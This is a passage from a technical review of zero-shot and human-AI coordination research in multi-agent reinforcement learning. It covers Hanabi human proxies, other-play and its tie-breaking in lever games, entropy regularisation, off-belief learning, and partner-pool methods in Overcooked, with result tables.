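High cross-play scores show that agents trained with the same method can play with each other, but people may use other conventions. Testing agents with people is slow and hard to repeat. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces artificial players that imitate people. The researchers first trained these players to copy moves from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on a public website. Pure imitators often failed in unfamiliar positions, so the researchers improved them with reinforcement learning while penalising departures from human play. The two-player versions chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time.

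Anyone can enter an agent, which then plays 1,000 games with these human proxies. The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train against them, and they released only 3,079 human games, to encourage methods that need little data. A game that loses all three lives scores zero. The first two-player results included:

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
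| Best response to an imitation of the released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play with PPO | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a description of the players' conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation of the released games | 2.12 | 0 |
| Human proxies with each other | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning came within 2 points of the proxies' own score without any human data. Other-play often played fairly well but lost many games completely, so its median was 5 points above its mean. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents and their earlier versions, had a mean similar to other-play's. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games and had no special training for Hanabi. With three players, it had the highest mean, 14.62, compared with 12.87 for other-play.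 However, Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of off-belief learning to test.

Human data helped much more when there was more of it. A best response to an imitator trained on the full set of two-player games scored 22.59, compared with 19.41 when the imitator used only the released games. In an earlier experiment with real players, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) found that two agents built from human data played better with a range of unfamiliar partners than experts with more than 500 hours of experience did. The experts were still clearly ahead when they played with other experts.

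All the games used to build the proxies follow conventions that one online community publishes and teaches, so an agent that scores well with the proxies may not score well with people outside that community. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies in games with human players.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much players in this community rely on such conventions. For each card played, they calculated the probability of a mistake based only on the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then compared the average with the actual mistake rate. The difference was 26.2 percentage points for people, 1.6 for level-1 off-belief agents and 21.7 for level-5 agents. A larger difference doesn't mean better play, since the level-5 agents had an average score of 24.16 and the people 18.52.

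People and agents differed most on hints that led a player to play a card other than the one hinted at. When people played a card immediately after a colour hint to a different card, they made mistakes 61 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. Level-5 agents made such plays only about a tenth as often, and their error rate was 14 points below the prediction. An agent can therefore play nearly perfectly with agents like itself and still miss part of what a human partner is trying to tell it. Language-model agents are trained on a great deal of human text, but Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that they also often fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, even in games much simpler than Hanabi.

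## The two-stage lever game: what other-play leaves undecided

Other-play stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels, such as the colour of a hint. But agents can still follow incompatible conventions that relabelling doesn't affect. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game. In each round, two agents each pull one of two levers, and they gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each agent sees which lever the other pulled.

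### Repeat or switch

If the agents have no shared names for the levers, they match half the time in the first round, so that round is worth 0 on average. After a match, they can use the lever they both just pulled as a reference point. They match again if both repeat it or both switch.

After a mismatch, the two agents match in the second round only if exactly one of them switches. Treutlein and colleagues count swapping the agents as a symmetry, so nothing in the game determines which one should switch.

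Suppose both agents repeat with probability r after a match and with probability s after a mismatch. Their second round is worth (2r − 1)² on average after a match and −(2s − 1)² after a mismatch. Each case occurs half the time, so the expected return over both rounds is

½(2r − 1)² − ½(2s − 1)².

This reaches its maximum of 1/2 when s is 1/2 and r is either 1 or 0. Always repeating and always switching after a match are therefore both optimal under other-play. But an agent that repeats and an agent that switches always fail in the second round after matching in the first:

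| After a match | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both repeat | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both switch | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One repeats, one switches | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

If each training run is equally likely to produce either policy, agents from separate runs score an average of 0 when paired, the same as agents that pull levers at random in both rounds.

Other-play doesn't prevent this because it renames the levers for the whole game. An agent that pulls lever 1 twice becomes one that pulls lever 2 twice, so it still repeats. Training therefore never pairs a repeating agent with a switching one.

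The tie disappears with ten levers. After a match, the agents can't distinguish between the nine other levers, so repeating the matched lever is the only reliable choice. After a mismatch, they choose at random between the two levers they have already pulled. Their expected return is −0.7, mostly because they rarely match in the first round.

Renaming the levers separately in each round would remove the tie in the two-lever game, but the players could then no longer coordinate by referring to the first round. Treutlein and colleagues point out that Harsanyi and Selten's general theory has this effect in the ten-lever game. It treats each decision as belonging to a separate agent whose options can be renamed independently, so the players choose at random in both rounds, for an expected payoff of −1.6.

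### The label-free coordination game

The original argument for other-play relied on an informal idea of designers who share no labels. Treutlein and colleagues make this precise by defining a game between the designers, called the label-free coordination game:

1. Each designer receives a copy of the original game with randomly renamed players, states, actions and observations.
2. Each designer uses a learning algorithm to train a policy for every player in that copy.
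3. The policies are translated back into the original names. The first designer contributes a policy for player 1 and the second contributes one for player 2.
4. Both designers receive the expected score of this new pair.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the single algorithm that gives the highest expected score when every designer uses it.

In the two-stage lever game, suppose an algorithm learns to repeat in a share w of its runs and to switch in the rest. Two designers who use it can expect an average payoff of ½(2w − 1)², which equals 1/2 only if w is 0 or 1. If the algorithm learns to repeat in 90% of runs, the average is 0.32.

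An algorithm that learns one policy in some training runs and the other policy in the rest still qualifies as other-play, because each policy maximises the other-play objective. But it is not an optimal solution to the designers' problem, which contradicts the original claim. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, 163 of 320 training runs produced one policy and 157 produced the other.

### Breaking the tie with a shared function

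Treutlein and colleagues solve this by having the designers agree on a tie-breaking function, which assigns a number to every policy. Each designer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest number. The function must give the same number to a policy and its relabelled versions, since the designers have no common labels.

Their implementation uses a neural network with random weights as a hash function, which turns each record of a game into an essentially arbitrary number. All designers use the same random seed for this network, so they get the same function. Before hashing a record, they replace the first lever that appears in it with 0 and the next new lever with 1. Pulling lever 1 twice and pulling lever 2 twice both become "0, 0", while switching becomes "0, 1". A policy's number is the average of the hash values over 2,048 sampled games.

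If both policies are equally likely, a designer who trains K policies misses the favoured one with probability 1/2ᴷ. The expected return is then ½(1 − 2/2ᴷ)², which is close to the maximum for quite small K:

| Policies trained per designer | Calculated return | Measured return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The measured figures come from only ten sets of policies, so they differ somewhat from the calculation.

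Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in every label-free coordination problem. No shared algorithm can beat the highest other-play score, because an algorithm that produces different policies in different runs is equivalent to a single policy that randomises between them, and that policy's other-play score can't exceed the highest one. In the lever game, for example, an algorithm that learns to repeat in half of all runs has the same expected return as one policy that repeats half the time. With tie-breaking, every designer selects the same policy up to relabelling, so they reach the highest score. It is also a Nash equilibrium for all the designers to use this algorithm.

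The theorem assumes that the function always ranks one of the best policies above all the others. Treutlein and colleagues prove that a modified version of their hash method satisfies this assumption with probability 1.

### Why an optimal solution defeats the purpose

Zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without arbitrary agreements made in advance, but a shared hash seed is such an agreement. It determines whether agents repeat or switch, though not which lever they pull. Treutlein and colleagues consider repeating the more reasonable policy, yet only 4 of the 20 hash seeds they tried led to it. A person who didn't know about the seed would probably repeat, and so fail to coordinate with most of these agents.

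A tie-breaking function could instead follow a principle that people find natural, such as preferring simpler policies or policies whose actions are more strongly correlated. Either principle would favor repeating. An arbitrary function could also be acceptable if a central authority can recommend it to everyone.

In some games, however, no policy that is optimal under other-play is a sensible choice for strangers. Treutlein and colleagues' example is the asymmetric lever game, which has three levers and three rounds. In the first two rounds, the agents gain 1 for matching on lever 1 or lever 2 and lose 1 otherwise. In the third round, they gain 1 if the first agent pulls lever 3, whatever the second agent does.

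This extra task makes the agents distinguishable, so a policy can specify which agent should switch after a first-round mismatch. They can then always match in the second round, for an expected total of 2. But nothing indicates which agent should switch, or whether the agents should repeat or switch after a match, so there are four incompatible policies. In 320 runs, other-play learned these four policies 44%, 21%, 19% and 16% of the time, and agents from separate runs averaged 0.90 when paired. With tie-breaking among 32 policies, the average rose to 1.97.

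Treutlein and colleagues would prefer agents that repeat their choice after a match and randomise after a mismatch. Such agents would average 1.5, which counts as worse than 2 in the label-free problem, so an optimal algorithm for that problem can never choose this strategy.

They conclude that the problem should be redefined so that designers can share high-level ideas for an algorithm but not its code, parameters or random seeds. This definition fits the original aim better, but it is hard to formalise because the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Many choices fall somewhere between "repeat what worked", which seems to be an idea, and a hash seed, which seems to be a detail. With language models, designers could share a high-level idea as a written principle.

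### Testing other-play across implementations

If designers share only an idea, their implementations will differ. In the August 2026 test described above, Wolski and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to other-play in the card game Yokai. They trained 176 policies with 22 implementations, all based on PPO, and kept only the 11 implementations with an average self-play score of at least 5. All of these used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The confidence intervals show how precise the two averages are:

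| Partners | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seed | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementation | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The test shows whether changing the implementation causes failures that changing the seed does not. In the two-stage lever game, this would happen if one implementation always learned to repeat and another always learned to switch. Agents from different seeds of the same implementation would score 1/2 together, but agents from different implementations would score −1/2. If each implementation instead learned each policy in half of its runs, agents would average 0 both within and across implementations, so the test would find no gap even though other-play had failed. The Yokai result therefore supports using different seeds as a stand-in for different implementations, but it doesn't show that other-play resolves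 ties.

With another base algorithm, such as Q-learning, other-play might favour different policies among those that tie, and another game might have more ties to break. One team wrote all 22 versions, so they probably vary less than versions written by separate teams, each interpreting a published description. Discarding the weak implementations made the group more uniform, though it was reasonable because a designer could do the same before deployment. The interval for partners from the same implementation is also wide enough that the test could have missed a gap of a few tenths of a point.

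Other evidence suggests that implementation details can matter. In Hanabi, other-play agents with different network designs learned different strategies. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity in OvercookedV2, a simulated kitchen where two agents prepare and deliver dishes. An earlier study had reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play in one kitchen layout. Benintendi and colleagues obtained 116.8 in the same layout by centring each agent's view on itself instead of using a fixed map. With the fixed map, agents developed extra conventions based on position, which relabelling the ingredients did not remove.

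### Learning a wider class of symmetries

One response is to train agents for a broader range of partners. Muglich and colleagues do this with expected return symmetries, introduced in the previous section, which include transformations that change a game's rules but turn its best self-play policies into equally good ones.

Suppose two agents get 1 immediately if they both choose A. If they both choose B, they get nothing at first and 1 in the next step. Swapping A and B changes when the reward arrives, so it isn't an ordinary symmetry, and other-play would treat the two conventions as unrelated and never test them against each other. But both are worth 1 in total, so the swap is an expected return symmetry. Muglich and colleagues' method found this symmetry in an experiment, although they had to add a small bias against the trivial solution of leaving the actions unchanged.

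The set of transformations must be broad enough to produce the partners an agent might meet, but not so broad that it produces bad ones. If it contains only the transformation that changes nothing, other-play is the same as self-play. If it contains every rearrangement of policies, the agent trains for a partner that is effectively random. Muglich and colleagues checked this balance in Hanabi by applying their learned transformations to trained policies. The other-play score fell only from 23.59 to 23.34, so the transformed partners were still good players.

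The improvement over plain PPO in Hanabi is even clearer in the median cross-play score than in the averages given earlier. The median rose from 0.12 to 22.03, and at least half of the pairs of plain PPO agents scored almost nothing.

The result in OvercookedV2 was much weaker. In a different layout from the one Benintendi and colleagues used, average cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap therefore shrank mostly because agents did worse with their own partners.

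Muglich and colleagues also tested a two-round game with three levers, where agents get 1 for a match and nothing for a mismatch. After a match, the agents repeat their choice. After a mismatch, both move to the lever neither has pulled. Their expected return is 1/3 in the first round plus 1 in the second, or 4/3. The agents from each of five independent designers learned exactly the six possible rearrangements of the levers, without being told them.

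The method still fails with two levers, as Muglich and colleagues acknowledge. Their transformations apply one fixed renaming of actions and observations throughout the game. No such renaming turns repeating into switching, so the two policies remain in separate groups, as they do under ordinary symmetries.

### Adding randomness during training

Training with a large reward for randomness can make separate runs reach the same symmetric policy, as Forkel and colleagues proved. The following game shows why this can produce good coordination. Both agents receive the payoff in each cell:

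| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, agents learn to choose A together or B together and receive 2. Agents from separate runs get −2 when their conventions clash, so they average 0. If both chose C, they would get 1 every time. C is also the best action against a partner who chooses at random, averaging 1, compared with 1/3 for A or B. A strong enough reward for randomness keeps each agent's partner close to random, so both learn to prefer C. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, the switch to C occurred when the entropy coefficient, which sets the strength of this reward, reached a threshold somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

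The two-stage lever game has no safe action like C. After a match, suppose the partner repeats with probability r. Repeating then has an average payoff of 2r − 1 and switching has the opposite payoff. With an entropy coefficient α, training comes to rest where

r = 1/(1 + e^(−2(2r − 1)/α)).

If α is 0.5, there are two stable solutions, in which the agents repeat about 98% or about 2% of the time, so separate runs can still clash. If α is 1 or more, the only solution is r = 1/2. All runs then agree, but only on pulling levers at random, so the second-round choice no longer depends on the first round and the expected return is 0 instead of 1/2.

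The theorem applies when the trainer's reward for randomness directly affects only the current choice. If the reward also counts an agent's expected future randomness, the agent may have a reason to break the symmetry. Forkel and colleagues illustrate this by adding a second round to the game above. The agents reach it only if they score 2, and it offers ten actions that all score 0. Because the agents can randomise there without losing points, a larger reward for randomness makes choosing A together or B together in the first round more attractive.

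In Hanabi, designers who use this method wouldn't need to agree on the exact coefficient, because agents trained with different coefficients coordinated almost perfectly if the coefficients were high enough and close to each other. But how high they had to be depended on the network. Agents that remembered only their last observation needed much higher coefficients, so the instruction "use a high coefficient" leaves out some important details.

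### Fixing how agents interpret past actions

In off-belief learning, agents interpret past actions as if a fixed starting policy had chosen them, but assume that everyone will play well from now on. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proves that each starting policy leads to exactly one new policy, provided that players act in turn and choose actions with a fixed degree of randomness. This is because the value of the last move depends only on the fixed beliefs, and each earlier move can be worked out from the moves that follow it. The method needs no list of symmetries, but first-level agents learn nothing from a partner's intentions. In Hanabi, level 1 scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, and level 4 scored 24.10 and 23.76. Other-play with the same network design scored 24.14 and 21.77. Each higher level needs a new model of beliefs and more training. In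 Forkel and colleagues' experiments, a six-level run took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor, while a run of PPO with a high entropy coefficient took more than 40. When players move simultaneously, the result may not be unique. In a one-round matching game, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can reach either equilibrium. A designer can instead put the moves in order and hide the first one until both players have acted, but the order may affect the result. In the lever game, the second player then treats the first player's hidden move as random and has no reason to prefer either lever, so both players choose at random.

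### Using a partner's attention as a signal

The methods above change which policies agents learn but give them no new information about their partner. In October 2026, Benintendi and colleagues proposed letting agents see where their partner's attention is directed so that they can coordinate during the game. Two strangers do something similar when they look at the same object before reaching for it.

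The MATE method adds two things to other-play. At each step, an agent receives a map, translated into its own labels, of the parts of the image that its partner's neural network weighted most heavily in the previous step. During training, the agent also learns to attend to the objects that its partner will attend to next, with more weight on the near future.

MATE was tested in a game where two agents must pick the same one of five cards. The agents have seven steps to attend to cards before they make a private choice. Other-play removes conventions such as "always pick the green card" but provides nothing to replace them, so agents match only about a fifth of the time. Benintendi and colleagues tried different entropy coefficients, but none raised the cross-play match rate above this level. MATE agents matched 87.2% of the time in self-play and 82.3% in cross-play.

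Each part of the method was necessary in this game. Without other-play, agents matched perfectly in self-play but only at chance level with partners from other runs. Without the partner's map, or without training to attend to relevant objects, they did no better than chance.

The benefits varied in more complex tasks. The first was a grid game in which two agents had to collect apples together, and the second was OvercookedV2. Average cross-play scores were:

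| Method | Apple collecting | OvercookedV2 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.229 | 104.2 |
| PPO with a high entropy coefficient | Not stated | 125.3 |
| MATE | 0.446 | 132.2 |

MATE nearly doubled PPO's score in the apple game, where several apples were equally good targets and the agents had little time to agree on one. In OvercookedV2, its lead over the high-entropy method was well within statistical uncertainty. The agents' views of the kitchen overlapped in only about 262 of 400 steps, which limited the use of shared attention.

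These comparisons also favor MATE because its agents receive information from inside their partner's network while they play. Independent designers would have to agree on a format for that information and build agents that provide it. The format is the kind of implementation detail that Treutlein and colleagues wanted to rule out, although one agreement could cover many games. Training also requires software that identifies the relevant objects. Benintendi and colleagues tested only AI partners, so it is unknown whether the signal would help an agent coordinate with a person.

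## Overcooked: how the pool of training partners shapes behaviour

Other-play changes how agents see a game while they train with copies of themselves. A trainer can instead give an agent many different partners, so that it can't rely on the habits of one. Researchers have tested this approach mostly in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and a score. The choice of partners influences which conventions the agent learns.

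### The kitchen and its conventions

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of Overcooked. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points.

The kitchen's layout determines which conventions are possible. In Coordination Ring, a narrow corridor runs around a central counter. The players work smoothly if both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise, but otherwise they block each other.

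Counter Circuit is a larger ring where players can also divide the work in different ways. Each player can carry onions around the ring and make soup alone, or one can pass onions across the counter while the other cooks and serves. Passing is faster, but only if the partner picks up the onions.

### Self-play agents that failed with people

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play, some in a population of three agents that learned together, and some alongside a model that imitated human players. They then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. The overall differences were statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population).

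The advantage over self-play depended somewhat on which games were counted. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The agents' habits help explain the failures. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot, but people used both. An agent would wait for someone to serve the soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, agents usually expected traffic in one direction for each part of the task and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

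### Fictitious Co-Play

The three-agent population did no better because agents that learn together tend to adopt the same conventions. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoided this by training the partners separately. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play with different seeds. Because they never meet, they can settle on different conventions.
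2. Keep three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it earned about half its final score, and the final one. This gives 96 partners with different levels of skill.
3. Stop training these partners and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

The new agent maximises its average score over the pool,

(1/96) Σ J(π, πᵢ),

where J(π, πᵢ) is its expected score with partner i. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. It has a memory, which lets it respond to what its partner has done so far in the game.

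Strouse and colleagues varied the pool and tested the resulting agents with a model of human play. The average numbers of soups delivered per game were:

| Self-play runs in the pool | Versions kept from each run | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Untrained, half-trained and final | 10.6 |
| 32 | Final only | 4.7 |
| 4 | Untrained, half-trained and final | 8.4 |
| 128 | Untrained, half-trained and final | 10.8 |
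| 32, with varied network designs | Final only | 7.0 |

A pool of 12 partners of mixed skill worked better than a pool of 32 experts. This suggests that the benefit came more from exposure to clumsy or inactive partners than from the variety of expert conventions.

In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. They delivered more soups when paired with a Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained in self-play, in a jointly trained population or with a human model (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents, though their preference over agents trained with the human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, Fictitious Co-Play agents used their favourite pot about 56% of the time and people used theirs 57% of the time, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

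### Making the pool more diverse

Different seeds don't guarantee different conventions. Trajectory Diversity, which Lupu and colleagues published in 2021, therefore rewards the partners for behaving differently from one another. It trains n partners and a best-response agent, BR, at the same time. As *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) sets out, the method maximises

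J(BR) + α JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) + Σ [J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ)].

J(BR) and J(πᵢ) are self-play scores, and J(BR, πᵢ) is the best-response agent's score with partner i. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the partners' trajectories, or courses of play, differ. It equals the entropy (randomness) of the pool's combined behaviour minus the average entropy of each partner's behaviour. The coefficient α sets the weight of diversity relative to the score.

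*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) rewards only the entropy of the partners' average policy. The difference shows up in a pool of two partners who each make a single choice of direction:

| Partners | Entropy of the average policy | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Both go clockwise | 0 | 0 |
| One goes clockwise, the other anticlockwise | 0.69 | 0.69 |
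| Both choose at random | 0.69 | 0 |

Entropy alone therefore can't distinguish two opposite conventions from two partners that act at random. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence can also reward differences that don't matter. A partner that steps right then down follows a different trajectory from one that steps down then right, although both may need the same help.

Another approach is to look for partners that score well with copies of themselves but badly with one another. On its own, this could reward partners for sabotaging any agent they recognise as unfamiliar. The CoMeDi method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) discourages this with additional training that mixes the two kinds of pairing. In a study of 25 people playing Coordination Ring, CoMeDi was the only method tested that beat the average score people got with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). In situations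 where CoMeDi's conventions called for different actions, the ordinary self-play convention matched people's behaviour best only half the time, so a pool containing just that convention would have prepared an agent poorly for the other half.

### The pool as a selection choice

Training with a pool of partners doesn't by itself teach an agent the choice that careful strangers would both make. In the lever game, self-play partners each pull one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, and none pulls the only lever that gives 0.9. If the pool is spread evenly over the nine, an agent expects about 0.11 from pulling any of them and nothing from the 0.9 lever. It therefore learns to pull one of the nine, and does no better with strangers than an ordinary self-play agent.

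Adding untrained partners doesn't change this. If a third of the pool pulls levers at random, the 0.9 lever has an expected payoff of only 0.03, compared with about 0.11 for each of the others. The trainer would have to add partners that deliberately pull the 0.9 lever. If they make up a share s of the pool, the agent prefers that lever when

0.9s > (1 − s)/9,

which means that s must be above about 11%. By setting that share, the trainer decides which convention the agent learns.

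An agent that can watch its partner can also adapt during play. If the lever game lasts many rounds and the partner always pulls the same lever, the agent can pull that lever from the second round on. Overcooked gives agents time to observe and adapt too, which helps explain why pools work much better there than in a single round of the lever game.

The pool must still make adapting worthwhile. Suppose that 30 of 32 partners in Coordination Ring walk clockwise and that a game succeeds only if both players go the same way. An agent that always walks clockwise succeeds with 94% of the pool. Checking the partner's direction first can add at most 6 percentage points, so if the agent loses more by checking than it gains, it learns not to check. It then fails with anyone who walks anticlockwise, even if that is half of the people it later meets.

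A pool can also leave out a convention. In one kitchen in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), players can make onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many more moves, so self-play partners all make onion soup. An agent trained with them ruined a person's plan to make tomato soup. More seeds wouldn't solve this, because every run maximises the same score. The paper argues that the pool should also include partners with preferences that lower the score.

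Even a pool that contains the right conventions may not produce an adaptive agent. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues tested this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), using a 16-round signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number or declines to guess. Bob learns the true number after each round, so he could gradually work out Alice's code. But as the pool of Alices grew, a single Bob trained with all of them increasingly settled on one fixed policy that worked tolerably with most. Ni and colleagues got better results by grouping partners that played well together, training a specialist for each group and choosing a specialist during play. In Overcooked too, this method's advantage over a single agent grew with the pool.

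### How much of the difficulty came from conventions

An agent can fail with a new partner even when their conventions are compatible, because the partner may lead it into a situation it has never seen. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a variant of the cat and dog game in which Alice presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of its two bulbs, the odd-numbered one for one animal and the even-numbered one for the other, so Bob can always identify the animal without a convention. Bobs trained in self-play still failed with new Alices because they had seen only the bulbs their own partner used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

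To see how much this problem mattered in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in self-play but changed where their training games began. They repeatedly paired the agents, saved every tenth state from the resulting games and started later self-play games from those states. Agents never learned alongside one another, but they did practise in situations that strangers might create. The average scores were:

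| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the five kitchens had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play to begin with. In the other three, the added states removed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the difficulty and that Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. The evidence for this is weaker in Coordination Ring, where agents can adopt either of two walking directions as a convention and a gap of 71 points remained.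 The ten agents also drew their starting states from a shared collection, so their training wasn't fully independent.

OvercookedV2 makes conventions matter more. Players see only part of the kitchen, and in some layouts only one of them can see which recipe to cook. That player can signal the recipe by an agreed code, such as placing a certain ingredient on the counter, or pay to press a button that displays it. In the simplest of these layouts, incorrect deliveries could push scores below zero:

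| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Self-play with added states | 156 | −17 |
| Other-play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 | 46 |

Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score here, but that score was far below what self-play agents achieved with their own partners. Its self-play score was also low, possibly because the agent had trained only with fixed partners that could not adapt to it. Gessler and colleagues note that their partner pool was fairly small and that a larger one might have helped.

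### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. In its simplest game, two agents must move to different target squares, one above them and one below. Self-play agents learn a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails if the partner learned the opposite. Jha and colleagues moved the agents and targets at random before each game, so "red goes up" no longer worked and the agents needed a more general rule. These agents had never seen the original layout, but they scored 0.931 there with new partners, where perfect adaptation would score 0.955.

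For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained agents in self-play for 3 billion steps in kitchens it generated. The agents never trained in the five standard kitchens, but they had higher cross-play scores there than agents trained specifically for each one. Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero in 100 new kitchens because they had learned sequences of movements that fitted only one floor plan.

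In a study with 80 human participants, the cross-environment agents scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner act randomly some of the time. Unlike the cross-environment agents, E3T had trained in the test kitchens. People rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptive and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. These agents tended to move out of a person's way even when doing so lost points.

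Varying the environment removes only conventions that depend on its details. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) used a game in which two agents must meet at the same one of two goals. Moving the goals around doesn't determine which one the agents should choose, and agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method did worse with new partners than with familiar ones. Zhang, Liang and colleagues therefore varied both partners and environments. They trained a pool of partners across many kitchens, then trained a new agent with that pool, also across many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. With new partners and new goal locations, it scored about twice as high as an agent trained only across environments. In an Overcooked study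 with 73 people, it had the highest average score of the six methods tested, although it had never trained in the two test kitchens.

### Blocking states to create new partners

A trainer can also create varied partners without changing the kitchen or training a separate population. In May 2026, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, did this by penalising partners for approaching a chosen state. If the usual reward is r and the distance to the blocked state is d, the partner's reward becomes

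r − α/(d + ε),

where α sets the strength of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For example, blocking a position on the usual route makes the partner find another way to complete the task. One policy learns to handle all the blocked states, since it receives the current one as an input. The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners, without knowing which state they are avoiding.

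Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a dish, would produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates ΔV, the amount by which blocking a state lowers the expected score, and chooses each state to block with probability proportional to e^(−βΔV). Early in training β is 0, so every state is equally likely to be blocked. β then rises to 1, which makes a state with ΔV = 3 about a twentieth as likely to be blocked as one with ΔV = 0.

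Kang and colleagues first tested a game in which four agents must cover four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, and agents from separate runs often learn incompatible assignments. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners but 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play with ten training runs raised the cross-play score only to 236, since ten runs can cover at most ten of the 24 assignments. State blocking raised it to 957.

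It also had the highest cross-play scores in Overcooked:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment training | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

In Counter Circuit, the score fell from 168 to 119 when all states remained equally likely to be blocked, and to 38 without the state-blocking partners. Forty people played with agents trained by seven methods, and the agents trained with state blocking had the highest average score in all five standard kitchens.

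The comparison somewhat favours state blocking, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each kitchen. They also trained the Fictitious Co-Play agents for 30 million steps, compared with a billion in the original study. In both of their test games, agents can see the whole environment, so they can often infer a partner's convention by watching the partner move. They did not test state blocking in OvercookedV2, where a partner's signal may be the only clue to the recipe.

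## Diplomacy: self-play equilibria that people do not share

In Overcooked and Hanabi, all players share one score, but the board game Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition, because players need temporary allies and only one can win. Self-play produced an agent that beat top players in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, the same method led to equilibria that people don't follow, and the agent did no better than an average human player. Researchers got much better results by keeping agents close to recorded human play.

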